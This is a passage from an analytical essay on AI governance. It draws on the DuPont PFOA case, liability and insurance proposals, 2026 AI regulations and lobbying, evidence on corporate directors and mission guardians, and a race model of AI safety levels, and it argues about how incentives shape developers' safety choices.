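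Shapira and Zingales think the chance looked lower than that. DuPont paid as much as it did only after four unlikely events. The neighbours found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. He obtained unusually candid emails. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyer's team spent settlement money on a huge health study instead of sharing it out. If each event had an even chance, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time. That figure probably understates the chance, because something else might have exposed DuPont otherwise. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered a limited amnesty to companies that reported chemical risks late. It received 11,000 reports, about four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Companies had evidently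 been withholding such information, usually without being punished.

The documents show that DuPont treated its workers and its neighbours differently. When tests on seven pregnant workers found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the babies had birth defects, DuPont moved its female employees out of the unit but did not warn the people who were drinking the water. Unlike the employees, who dealt with DuPont every day, the neighbours did not know they had anything to bargain over. The documents do not show executives calculating the odds of getting caught, and nothing in them suggests that DuPont's directors or chief executive took part.

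Secrecy and delay, rather than the judgment-proof problem, weakened the law's effect on DuPont, which could afford its penalties. If the penalties had come ten years sooner, their value in 1984 would have been $255 million, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below 7.4 percent. Some AI harms would be discovered much faster than PFOA's were. The victim of a cyberattack usually notices within weeks or months, and investigators may be able to trace the attack to a particular model. A slow effect on users' mental health would be more like PFOA, since the developer would hold most of the evidence and could choose not to study it. In 1991, DuPont executives decided to "do the study after we are sued" when the company's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure.

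### What happened when liability weakened

DuPont is only one company, but *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021) studies what thousands of companies do when the law reduces the amount they could have to pay.

American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. When a subsidiary cannot afford to, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Some federal appeals courts used to allow this if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court restricted it to parents that had directly operated the polluting plant. The decision made little difference in regions where courts already took the narrower view, so Akey and Appel could use plants there as a comparison. They also compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, in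 case something else had changed for a particular company or product.

Where parent companies gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic releases into the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent over the next five years. The plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer of the process changes that reduce pollution, and their output did not rise. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay for a clean-up, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. Investors seem to have welcomed the extra protection, since the shares of the most exposed parents gained about 1 percent around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

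This result partly supports defenders of shareholder value. It shows that companies respond to liability, so stronger liability should make them more careful without any change to their boards. The increase in pollution was fairly small, perhaps because the plants still had other reasons to limit it. But it came from a legal change that affected only parents of insolvent subsidiaries. An AI developer facing large claims could try to limit its liability in a similar way, by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets.

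### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes the most developed scheme for making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk. He begins with two weaknesses in American law. First, victims usually have to prove that a developer was negligent by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and not releasing the model doesn't count as one. Second, most of the expected harm lies in disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation.

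To deal with the first problem, he would make developers strictly liable, just as courts already hold people strictly liable for some unusually dangerous activities. In an essay for the magazine Noema, he compares developing frontier AI to "housing wild animals or blasting dynamite".

Weil's answer to the second problem is to charge for a catastrophe before it happens, through *punitive damages*, which are payments beyond what compensates victims for their harm. A court could award them if a model caused a smaller accident and the precautions that would have prevented it would also have made a catastrophe less likely. He would base the amount on the catastrophe that did not occur.

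In the release example, a developer worth $100bn can spend $10bn on a delay that cuts the chance of $1,000bn of harm from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The developer could not pay for $900bn of that harm, so an immediate release leaves $18bn of expected harm (2 percent of $900bn) that ordinary damages would not cover. Suppose the release also carries a 20 percent chance of a near miss that does $100 million of damage, and the delay would cut that chance to 5 percent. A punitive award of $90bn after a near miss would add the missing $18bn to the developer's expected liability, because 20 percent of $90bn is $18bn. The table compares this case with one in which near misses are half as likely.

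| | Near miss has a 20 percent chance, or 5 percent after the delay | Near miss has a 10 percent chance, or 2.5 percent after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive award needed | $90bn | $180bn |
| Punitive award the company could pay | $90bn | About $100bn |
| Expected punitive damages the delay avoids | $13.5bn | $7.5bn |
| Expected liability for the catastrophe itself that the delay avoids | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
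| What the developer does, if waiting costs $10bn | Waits, to save $15bn | Releases, because waiting saves only $9bn |

In the first case, the developer bears exactly the $15bn of expected harm that the delay would avoid. In the second, the judgment-proof problem returns, because the award needed is more than the company could pay. In the comments on his 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected few near misses. He also warns that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making the catastrophe much less likely, so he wants courts to give heavy weight to how closely a near miss is linked to the catastrophe.

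Current law is another obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is the most likely way to change both rules. But the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards much above nine times the victims' compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and a $90 billion award for $100 million of damage would be 900 times the compensation.

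Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties do not reduce a company's incentive to hide information, and may increase it. A developer that faced a $90bn award for a near miss would have a strong reason to keep the near miss secret. Weil's plan therefore needs reliable incident reporting, and probably also rewards for whistleblowers, which Shapira and Zingales recommend to expose pollution.

### How much insurers can carry

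Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer would cover it at a price the developer could afford. This might help where near misses are rare, because a cautious insurer could refuse cover even if the developer's leaders underrated the danger.

But insurers can cover only a small part of a catastrophe. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than about $20bn of cover. In the release example, a fair premium for that much cover would be $400 million for an immediate release and $100 million after the safety work. No developer would delay the release to save $300 million in premiums if it lost $10bn by doing so. The insurer would have more influence if it refused to sell a policy,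 because the developer could not legally release the model without one. The insurer would then be acting as a licensing authority, although it would lose the same $20bn whether the accident cost $20bn or $1,000bn.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks that an inability to pay is not the industry's main problem, because the largest technology companies could easily survive a $20bn bill. But Trout chose that figure because insurers could cover it, so this doesn't show that the companies could pay for a $1,000bn catastrophe. Trout's other reasons for expecting too little safety work are more persuasive. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous, their rivals can copy safety research without paying for it, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Trout would therefore require insurance only for catastrophes, ideally from a single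 insurer that the main developers jointly own. Each developer would then have a financial reason to monitor the others.

Nuclear power offers a model for covering losses that private insurers cannot. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the American scheme, in which reactor operators are strictly liable, private insurers cover part of the risk and the federal government provides a backstop. Trout proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers alone would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to carry insurance.

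If the government covered the rest for free, the public would bear the largest losses and developers would have little reason to prevent them. Trout suggests the government could instead charge a premium that reflects the risk. In the release example, a fair premium for the $980bn above private cover would be $19.6bn for an immediate release and $4.9bn after the safety work. The $14.7bn difference would be enough to make the developer wait. Such a premium comes closest to the price on harm, paid in advance, that the argument for shareholder value requires. But officials would have to estimate the chance of an accident with and without the delay, and they would face pressure to set the premium too low.

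Insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Since January 2026, new standard forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such exclusions. A few insurers sell separate AI policies, but these pay out at most $50 million.

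Insurers have good reason to be nervous. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Even so, in March 2026 over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that did not mention AI. If insurers have not priced a risk, their premiums give no one a reason to reduce it. Excluding AI from a policy at least makes the company bear its own losses, which may encourage it to be careful, but it leaves less money for victims if the company goes bankrupt.

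### What the law requires in December 2026

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard liability as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem of developers imposing risks on other people. His argument works well for accidents that a company can pay for, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have the better case on larger ones, because the company could not pay the full damages (the judgment-proof problem).

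The main rules for the most capable models contain little that would stop a release, however.

| Rule | What developers must do | Does it price harm, forbid conduct or require disclosure? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers | Mostly disclosure, though breaking one's own framework is a violation | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation |
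| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report a safety incident | Mostly disclosure | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Publish information about training data; for the most powerful models, also test for and reduce serious risks, keep the model secure and report incidents | Disclosure and required conduct; the regulator can also restrict or withdraw a model | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
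| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Promised conduct | Nobody directly, because the commitments are voluntary |

None of these rules makes a company pay in proportion to the harm it causes. Under SB 53, the largest penalty for one violation is $1 million, a ten-thousandth of the $10bn that the delay costs in the release example. The European fine can be far larger, but it depends on turnover, and a 3 percent fine would exceed $10bn only if the company's turnover were more than about $333bn. The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat, but the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models only since August 2026.

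Other laws do make companies pay for harm. Ordinary negligence law applies to AI developers in the United States. In the European Union, product liability rules that apply from December 9, 2026 will make producers of defective software pay for deaths, injuries and property damage, even without proof of negligence. These rules work best when the victim can identify the product and the company can pay.

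Disclosure may help such cases indirectly. A developer that publishes a safety framework gives victims a standard to cite in court if it fails to follow its own rules. DuPont's neighbours had no such standard, and found out about PFOA only after a farmer's cattle died and his lawyer obtained the company's files. But SB 53 relies on developers to report their own incidents, and companies can get round that kind of duty. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made it harder for regulators to connect them. When tests found the chemical above the company's own safety limit of one part per billion, DuPont raised the limit to 150 parts per billion.

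Outside auditors could check what a developer reports. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards. Good auditors may also be hard to find. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 firms offering to check AI systems in Britain, but few if any have accreditation from the national body. A developer that pays its auditor can also replace it with a more lenient one. If a company broke its promise, the White House could embarrass it or buy from other companies, and an attorney general might sue if the company had misled the public. An injured outsider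 could not sue just because the company had failed to hire an auditor.

### Asking a court to stop development

Public Citizen and other nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, which these rules do not do. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

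A court order, like a safety rule, would avoid the judgment-proof problem. It would also bind all five companies at once, so none would lose customers to the others by stopping. But private plaintiffs can sue under California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about, and most people whom an AI catastrophe might kill have lost nothing yet. A judge may also doubt that a court should decide whether a whole technology's benefits justify its risks, especially when legislatures have considered the question and chosen to require disclosure. The attorney general does not need to show a loss of his own, and his suit against OpenAI asks for specific changes in how the company works, which is a more manageable request for a judge than a general halt.

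### Companies that help to write the rules

Regulation protects outsiders less well when the companies it restrains can weaken it. DuPont and other large chemical companies lobbied hard over the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The final law treated chemicals already in use, including PFOA, as safe unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of the evidence. When the EPA took an interest in PFOA, DuPont hired two former senior EPA officials to handle communications with the agency.

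AI safety bills have also become milder before taking effect. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on disclosure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million.

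Lobbying is not the only possible explanation. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them, which is a reasonable criticism. But the companies are spending more on influence. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress.

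Leading the Future argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China, and that Congress should set one national standard. The argument is serious because a developer cannot easily build a different model for each state, but its strength depends on how strict the national standard would be. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Because developers do not all lobby for weaker rules, this industry is harder to judge than the chemical industry was in the 1970s.

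Anthropic's draft bill shows why the company's support for regulation does not settle whether regulation would protect the public. Anthropic had circulated the bill confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the release example, a judge might well decide that a 2 percent chance of an accident was not imminent, even though the expected harm is $20bn. Anthropic replied that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

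The shareholder value norm makes this problem worse because it gives directors the same reason to fight a costly safety law as to cut any other cost. A company could limit its own lobbying without asking its directors to balance everyone's interests in every decision. One way is to require three-quarters votes for political spending, as Elizabeth Warren's bill did. Another is to extend OpenAI's mission-only rule explicitly to lobbying on safety laws.

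## Do directors protect outsiders when they are free to?

Where the law does not protect outsiders, they depend on directors choosing to do so. Bebchuk and Tallarita predict that directors will seldom make that choice, because shareholders elect them and companies pay them largely in shares. Supporters of stakeholder governance expect more protection. These predictions can be tested in the over 30 American states whose constituency statutes let directors weigh other groups' interests when someone offers to buy the company.

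### What directors bargained for

*For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined how directors used this freedom in 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. Each sale was worth at least $50 million, and each company was subject to the constituency statute of one of 17 states. Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and reward managers heavily for financial returns, so workers have reason to worry. Earlier research had found that employment at public companies falls by 13 percent in the two years after such a sale.

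The directors had room to bargain. Half of the negotiations took longer than 172 days, a rival made an offer in 44 percent of cases, and the buyer improved its terms in 78 percent. Bebchuk and colleagues read the sale agreements and the documents shareholders received before voting to see who gained.

| Group | What the directors obtained |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median premium of 25 percent over the earlier share price |
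| Top executives | As a team, a median gain of $13 million on their shares and $8 million in other payments; a promise to keep the chief executive in 27 percent of deals |
| Outside directors | As a group, a median gain of $8 million on their shares and about $1 million in other payments |
| Workers | Limits on firing in 3 percent of deals; a temporary guarantee of pay and benefits, usually for a year, in 68 percent |
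| Customers | One promise to keep to a privacy policy |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8 percent of deals, and to continue local investment or giving in 4 percent |

The workers' small gains were weaker than they look, because 94 percent of the agreements barred outsiders, including employees, from enforcing them. The buyers of Heinz, the food company, promised to keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh and continue its local giving. Two months after the sale closed in 2013, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Heinz's executives received about $179 million in job-related payments, plus the gains on their shares.

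Bebchuk and colleagues blame incentives for the results. Directors and executives owned shares, and a promise to workers that cost the buyer money would have lowered the price the buyer was willing to pay for them. The researchers doubted that the need for shareholders' approval explained the results. They also considered whether directors had misunderstood the statutes, but several of these laws are explicit. Iowa's, for example, allows directors to decide that other interests outweigh the shareholders' financial benefit.

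The study covers only completed sales, so it would miss a board that turned a buyer away to save jobs. Directors also have less reason to be generous in a sale, because many of them are about to leave and will never deal with the workers again. An AI developer's directors usually stay on after a release and have to deal with the results. But the directors in the study knew the workers, an advantage that most potential victims of an AI accident lack. Directors who would not spend a small part of a 25 percent premium on their own staff seem unlikely to spend $10bn on strangers, as the delay in the release example would require.

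Bebchuk, Kastiel and Anna Toniolo later made a similar complaint about Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. They said Twitter's leaders had disregarded the people the company had publicly promised to serve. A commentary on JD Supra, a legal news site, replied that this was no surprise, because Delaware law limits how far directors may consider such interests. That limit did not apply to the directors in the 110 sales.

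### Promises to serve everyone

Some directors might do more for outsiders once their company has publicly promised to. The Business Roundtable, the association of chief executives, had said since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders, so its 2019 promise to deliver value to everyone looked like a major change. Luigi Zingales, the economist who favours shareholder votes, called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite," according to Fortune (2021). On the promise's first two anniversaries, the association announced that its members had kept their word.

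Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, tested these rival views on the 128 American public companies that had signed. They reasoned that a company that meant its promise would change its own rules, so they read more than 600 corporate documents covering the next two years. Most of the companies that updated their governance guidelines reaffirmed that shareholders came first. Only one company's bylaws made any relevant mention of other groups. All of the companies still paid directors in ways that tied their wealth to the share price, and none tied their pay to results for workers or customers.

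The companies' replies to their shareholders are the most revealing evidence. Shareholders at 26 of them submitted proposals about putting the promise into practice. All 26 companies opposed the proposals, and most said explicitly that signing had not committed them to any change. Their lawyers may have chosen cautious wording to avoid lawsuits. Some companies may also have behaved better than their documents suggest, since a company can raise wages or cut pollution without changing its bylaws, and Bebchuk and Tallarita measured neither. But they remained free to stop whenever they liked. OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety is harder to abandon because it is in the company's charter.

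There is less evidence about public benefit corporations (PBCs), whose directors are required, not just allowed, to consider other people's interests. In 2021, Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon read the purpose statements of the most economically important PBCs and found that most of the statements were too vague to hold directors to. They doubted that the legal form alone would do much to move directors away from shareholder value.

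Spamann and Fisher explain that better evidence is hard to get because a change in a company's purpose probably has effects that are small or spread across the whole economy. Researchers struggle to separate such effects from everything else that is happening. The good studies find modest effects at most, even from German worker directors, who have real votes. Spamann and Fisher think the people who elect the board influence a company far more than the wording of its directors' duties does. If that is right, the most useful companies to study are those where someone other than the shareholders chooses the directors.

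### Guardians who answer to nobody

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) looked for companies with profit-seeking investors, a mission that can conflict sharply with profit, and guardians of that mission who choose their own successors. They found three: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

In economics, an *agent* is someone who acts for another person, the *principal*. A principal can usually dismiss the agent or tie the agent's pay to results. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals." Humanity cannot dismiss one of Anthropic's trustees, and nobody can measure humanity's benefit well enough to base a bonus on it.

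Critics usually worry that such guardians will do too little. A guardian who blocks a profitable release will anger investors, founders and staff who own shares, and will get no reward. Fried and Reiter agree, but think guardians may also do too much. A guardian with no stake in the company loses no money if a decision ruins it, and nobody with money at risk can intervene before that happens. The guardian also faces no penalty for failing to work out whether the decision will achieve its purpose.

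They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission. Suppose guardians who want the six-month delay in the release example dismiss the chief executive, and the staff leave for a rival that soon releases a similar model without the safety work. The shareholders lose far more than $10bn, and the public still faces $20bn of expected harm.

### The Ben & Jerry's boycott

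Ben & Jerry's was known for its progressive politics when the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. To win the deal, Unilever agreed that Ben & Jerry's would have an 11-member board, with nine independent directors who would choose one another and their successors, and two directors appointed by Unilever. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and it could stop the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways it reasonably thought would damage that integrity. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

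The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. The company announced that selling in occupied Palestinian territory was inconsistent with its values. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate by location, so Zinger could not stop selling there and continue elsewhere. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added to the announcement a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that promise.

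Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, Zinger sued, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz urged its chief executive to end the boycott. Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10bn. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fall at $20bn to $26bn over the following months.

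It is unclear how much of this loss the boycott caused. At about the same time, Unilever published disappointing results as rising commodity prices cut into its profits. Its failed bid for GSK's consumer health business in early 2022 also upset shareholders. By Gioino's figures, the states sold almost $1bn of holdings, less than 1 percent of Unilever's value of about $150bn. Sales on that scale rarely move a share price much. The lawsuits and political pressure were costly, but the $10bn is a poor estimate of what the guardians cost investors.

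The boycott also failed to end sales in the territories. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, in Israel and the territories, indefinitely. The board sued only after the transfer. That December it won a settlement in which Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond cooperative. The purchases were later set at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Fried and Reiter count this as money that the directors extracted for favoured causes. For the directors it was a partial success, though they returned to court in 2024, alleging that Unilever had breached the settlement, which Unilever denied.

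In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent imposed a nine-year limit on directors' service, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of these disputes.

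### Whether OpenAI repeated the pattern

Fried and Reiter see the same two problems in the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. When an executive told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that "the destruction of the company" could be consistent with their mission. Altman returned and most of the directors left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start rival companies, so the board's attempt to make OpenAI safer may have had the opposite effect.

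The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is weaker than it looks. WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal, did not attribute it to safety concerns. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives but argue that the result was the same. The motive still matters for their theory, because directors who acted for another reason were not showing too much zeal for a mission. Sutskever and Murati also signed the letter calling for Altman's return, so it is hard to say that his dismissal drove them out.

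OpenAI's investors did not lose their money either, and by March 2026 the company was worth about ten times as much. Even if the staff had moved to Microsoft, its shareholders would have gained part of what OpenAI's investors lost. A large loss for one company's investors can therefore be a much smaller loss for society.

Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, partly because the OpenAI Foundation can spend its share of the profits on causes its directors choose. If the foundation owns about a quarter of the company, the delay in the release example would cost it about $2.5bn it could otherwise give away. They expect the danger to grow as new directors arrive. For example, nobody in 2000 would have predicted that the Ben & Jerry's board would one day fight its owner over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

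### Companies that foundations control

Charitable foundations and trusts have controlled large companies for decades, often without such crises. The Milton Hershey School Trust holds about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate company Hershey and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

Fried and Reiter argue that these examples offer little reassurance about OpenAI, because the guardians in them want roughly what investors want. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation relies on the company's dividends for aims that include supporting medical research, hospitals and humanitarian causes. Both cases show that people who appoint their own successors can oversee a successful business for a long time, but they provide little evidence of whether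 such people would give up profits to protect outsiders.

In 2002 the trustees tried to sell Hershey so that the school would not depend so heavily on one business. After local protests, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and the trustees gave up. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that dropping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7bn. The attorney general protected a town that feared for its jobs but hurt the schoolchildren whose interests he was supposed to defend.

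Other companies have no outside investors to override. At Bosch, the German engineering group, a charitable foundation owns about 94 percent of the shares, and a separate trust holds almost all the votes. Even so, Bosch supplied engine control units containing software that helped carmakers cheat on emissions tests, and in 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined it €90 million for negligent supervision. Bosch could have been more careful without having to answer to outside investors, but someone inside the company still had to notice the problem and act on it.

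### Why Anthropic's investors could remove its guardians

Anthropic created its trust in 2023, two years after the Ben & Jerry's boycott and a few months before OpenAI's crisis. Its lawyers described the stockholders' power to change the trust without the trustees' consent as a "failsafe." Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch." They suggest that the risk of double trouble can explain why Anthropic included it, though they cite no evidence that the trust's designers were thinking of Ben & Jerry's.

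They expect this power to work mainly as a threat. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid decisions that most investors strongly oppose. They also expect investors to leave the trustees alone when humanity is really in danger, because investors will either agree with the trustees or fear public anger. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave investors another protection. Some board decisions could require either the consent of a particular investor-elected director or 61 percent of the board's votes, and the trust's four seats out of seven gave it only 57 percent.

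However, people disagree about when the danger is real. Test results that convince the trustees may not convince investors who stand to lose at least $8.5bn from the delay in the release example. A power that stops guardians from acting foolishly can therefore also stop them from acting on a warning that investors do not want to believe.

Since the listing in November 2026, outside investors have not been able to count on using this power without the founders. It therefore protects outside investors less than Fried and Reiter described in May, and the trustees depend more on the people they are supposed to check.

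Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement had not yet faced a real test, and that other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years. He also thinks that, even when the arrangement works, having to win over the trust or its directors can slow decisions in a fast-moving business. Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to let investors remove them. Gioino reports that Sutskever and Murati did not give their new companies guardians. Their choice shows that the idea has little appeal for founders, but it doesn't show whether guardians would protect the public.

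### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter's strongest claim rests on Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the only two companies whose investors could not remove the guardians. Both had a public crisis. But even if only one in four such companies ever had one, there would be a one in 16 chance that the first two both did.

Directors' successes in protecting outsiders are also harder to see than their failures. In 2008 the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's proposed closing its plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected, and by the board's account Unilever kept the plant open. OpenAI's safety committee requested two delays, which became public only because the committee's chair testified in court. Studies that rely on lawsuits and news reports will miss most decisions like these.

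An ice cream boycott is also a poor guide to how guardians would handle a catastrophic risk. People disagree deeply about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and Fried and Reiter argue that the board went beyond its mission, which the company's founding documents called "nonpartisan." Almost everyone, including investors, wants to avoid a pandemic, so a dispute over an AI release would mostly be about how likely the harm is, and guardians would need good evidence more than strong convictions.

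Guardians who do too little could also cause far more harm at an AI developer than at an ice cream company. In the larger case used earlier, the delay brings a net gain of $100bn. Suppose a crisis like OpenAI's would destroy $750bn, half the developer's value, and no rival gained any of it. The guardians would still do more good than harm if they were more than seven and a half times as likely to order a necessary delay as to cause such a crisis. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians.

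### What the evidence favours in a company's design

The evidence is clearest about selection and pay. Directors who owed their seats to shareholders and owned stock bargained hard for shareholders and for themselves, and did very little for anyone else, even where the law allowed them to do more. A company that wants its directors to protect outsiders should therefore let someone other than shareholders choose some of them, and should not pay those directors in stock. The evidence is much less clear about who should choose them. All three companies in Fried and Reiter's study let guardians pick their successors, so the study cannot show whether a court, a public body or a citizens' panel would choose better. These studies also do not show whether paying directors for safety would work.

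A veto is of little use if nobody can enforce it in time. In most of the 110 sales, the workers could not enforce the promises made to them, and the Ben & Jerry's board went to court after Unilever had transferred the rights. For an AI developer, this favours a power to halt a particular release and a right to go to court beforehand. Halting one release also gives staff less reason to revolt than dismissing the chief executive does, and OpenAI's safety committee has used its power without a revolt.

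None of these studies measured how much directors knew. OpenAI's board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward, and a board cannot veto a release it does not know about, however strong its legal powers. Giving boards independent technical staff and direct access to test results seems sensible, but the case for doing so rests more on common sense than on evidence.

Both crises suggest that someone should be able to remove guardians who behave recklessly. Fried and Reiter would give that power to investors, who have a strong reason to remove guardians who do too much but no financial reason to remove those who do too little. A court or an attorney general could deal with both failings, but an elected official may have other aims, as in the Hershey case. Fixed terms agreed at the start would at least let a company replace guardians without waiting for a crisis, and would be harder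 to abuse than the limit Magnum imposed during a dispute.

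## Can one company hold back when its rivals and financiers do not?

Directors with good evidence of danger and the power to delay a release may still allow it because they expect a rival to release something similar. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of this problem.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success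 is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose capability can fall anywhere between 0 and *μ* with equal likelihood, and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Each of the *n* teams then settles on a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n)

or on complete safety if that figure is above 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams produce a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely. Knowledge makes things worse. If two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay in front.

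When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. A company far ahead of its rivals can therefore give up some of its lead for safety and still win, but if a company level with its rivals holds back, it only changes who wins.

### When waiting alone reduces the danger

The model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real companies can also cause separate accidents, which greatly changes what one careful company can achieve.

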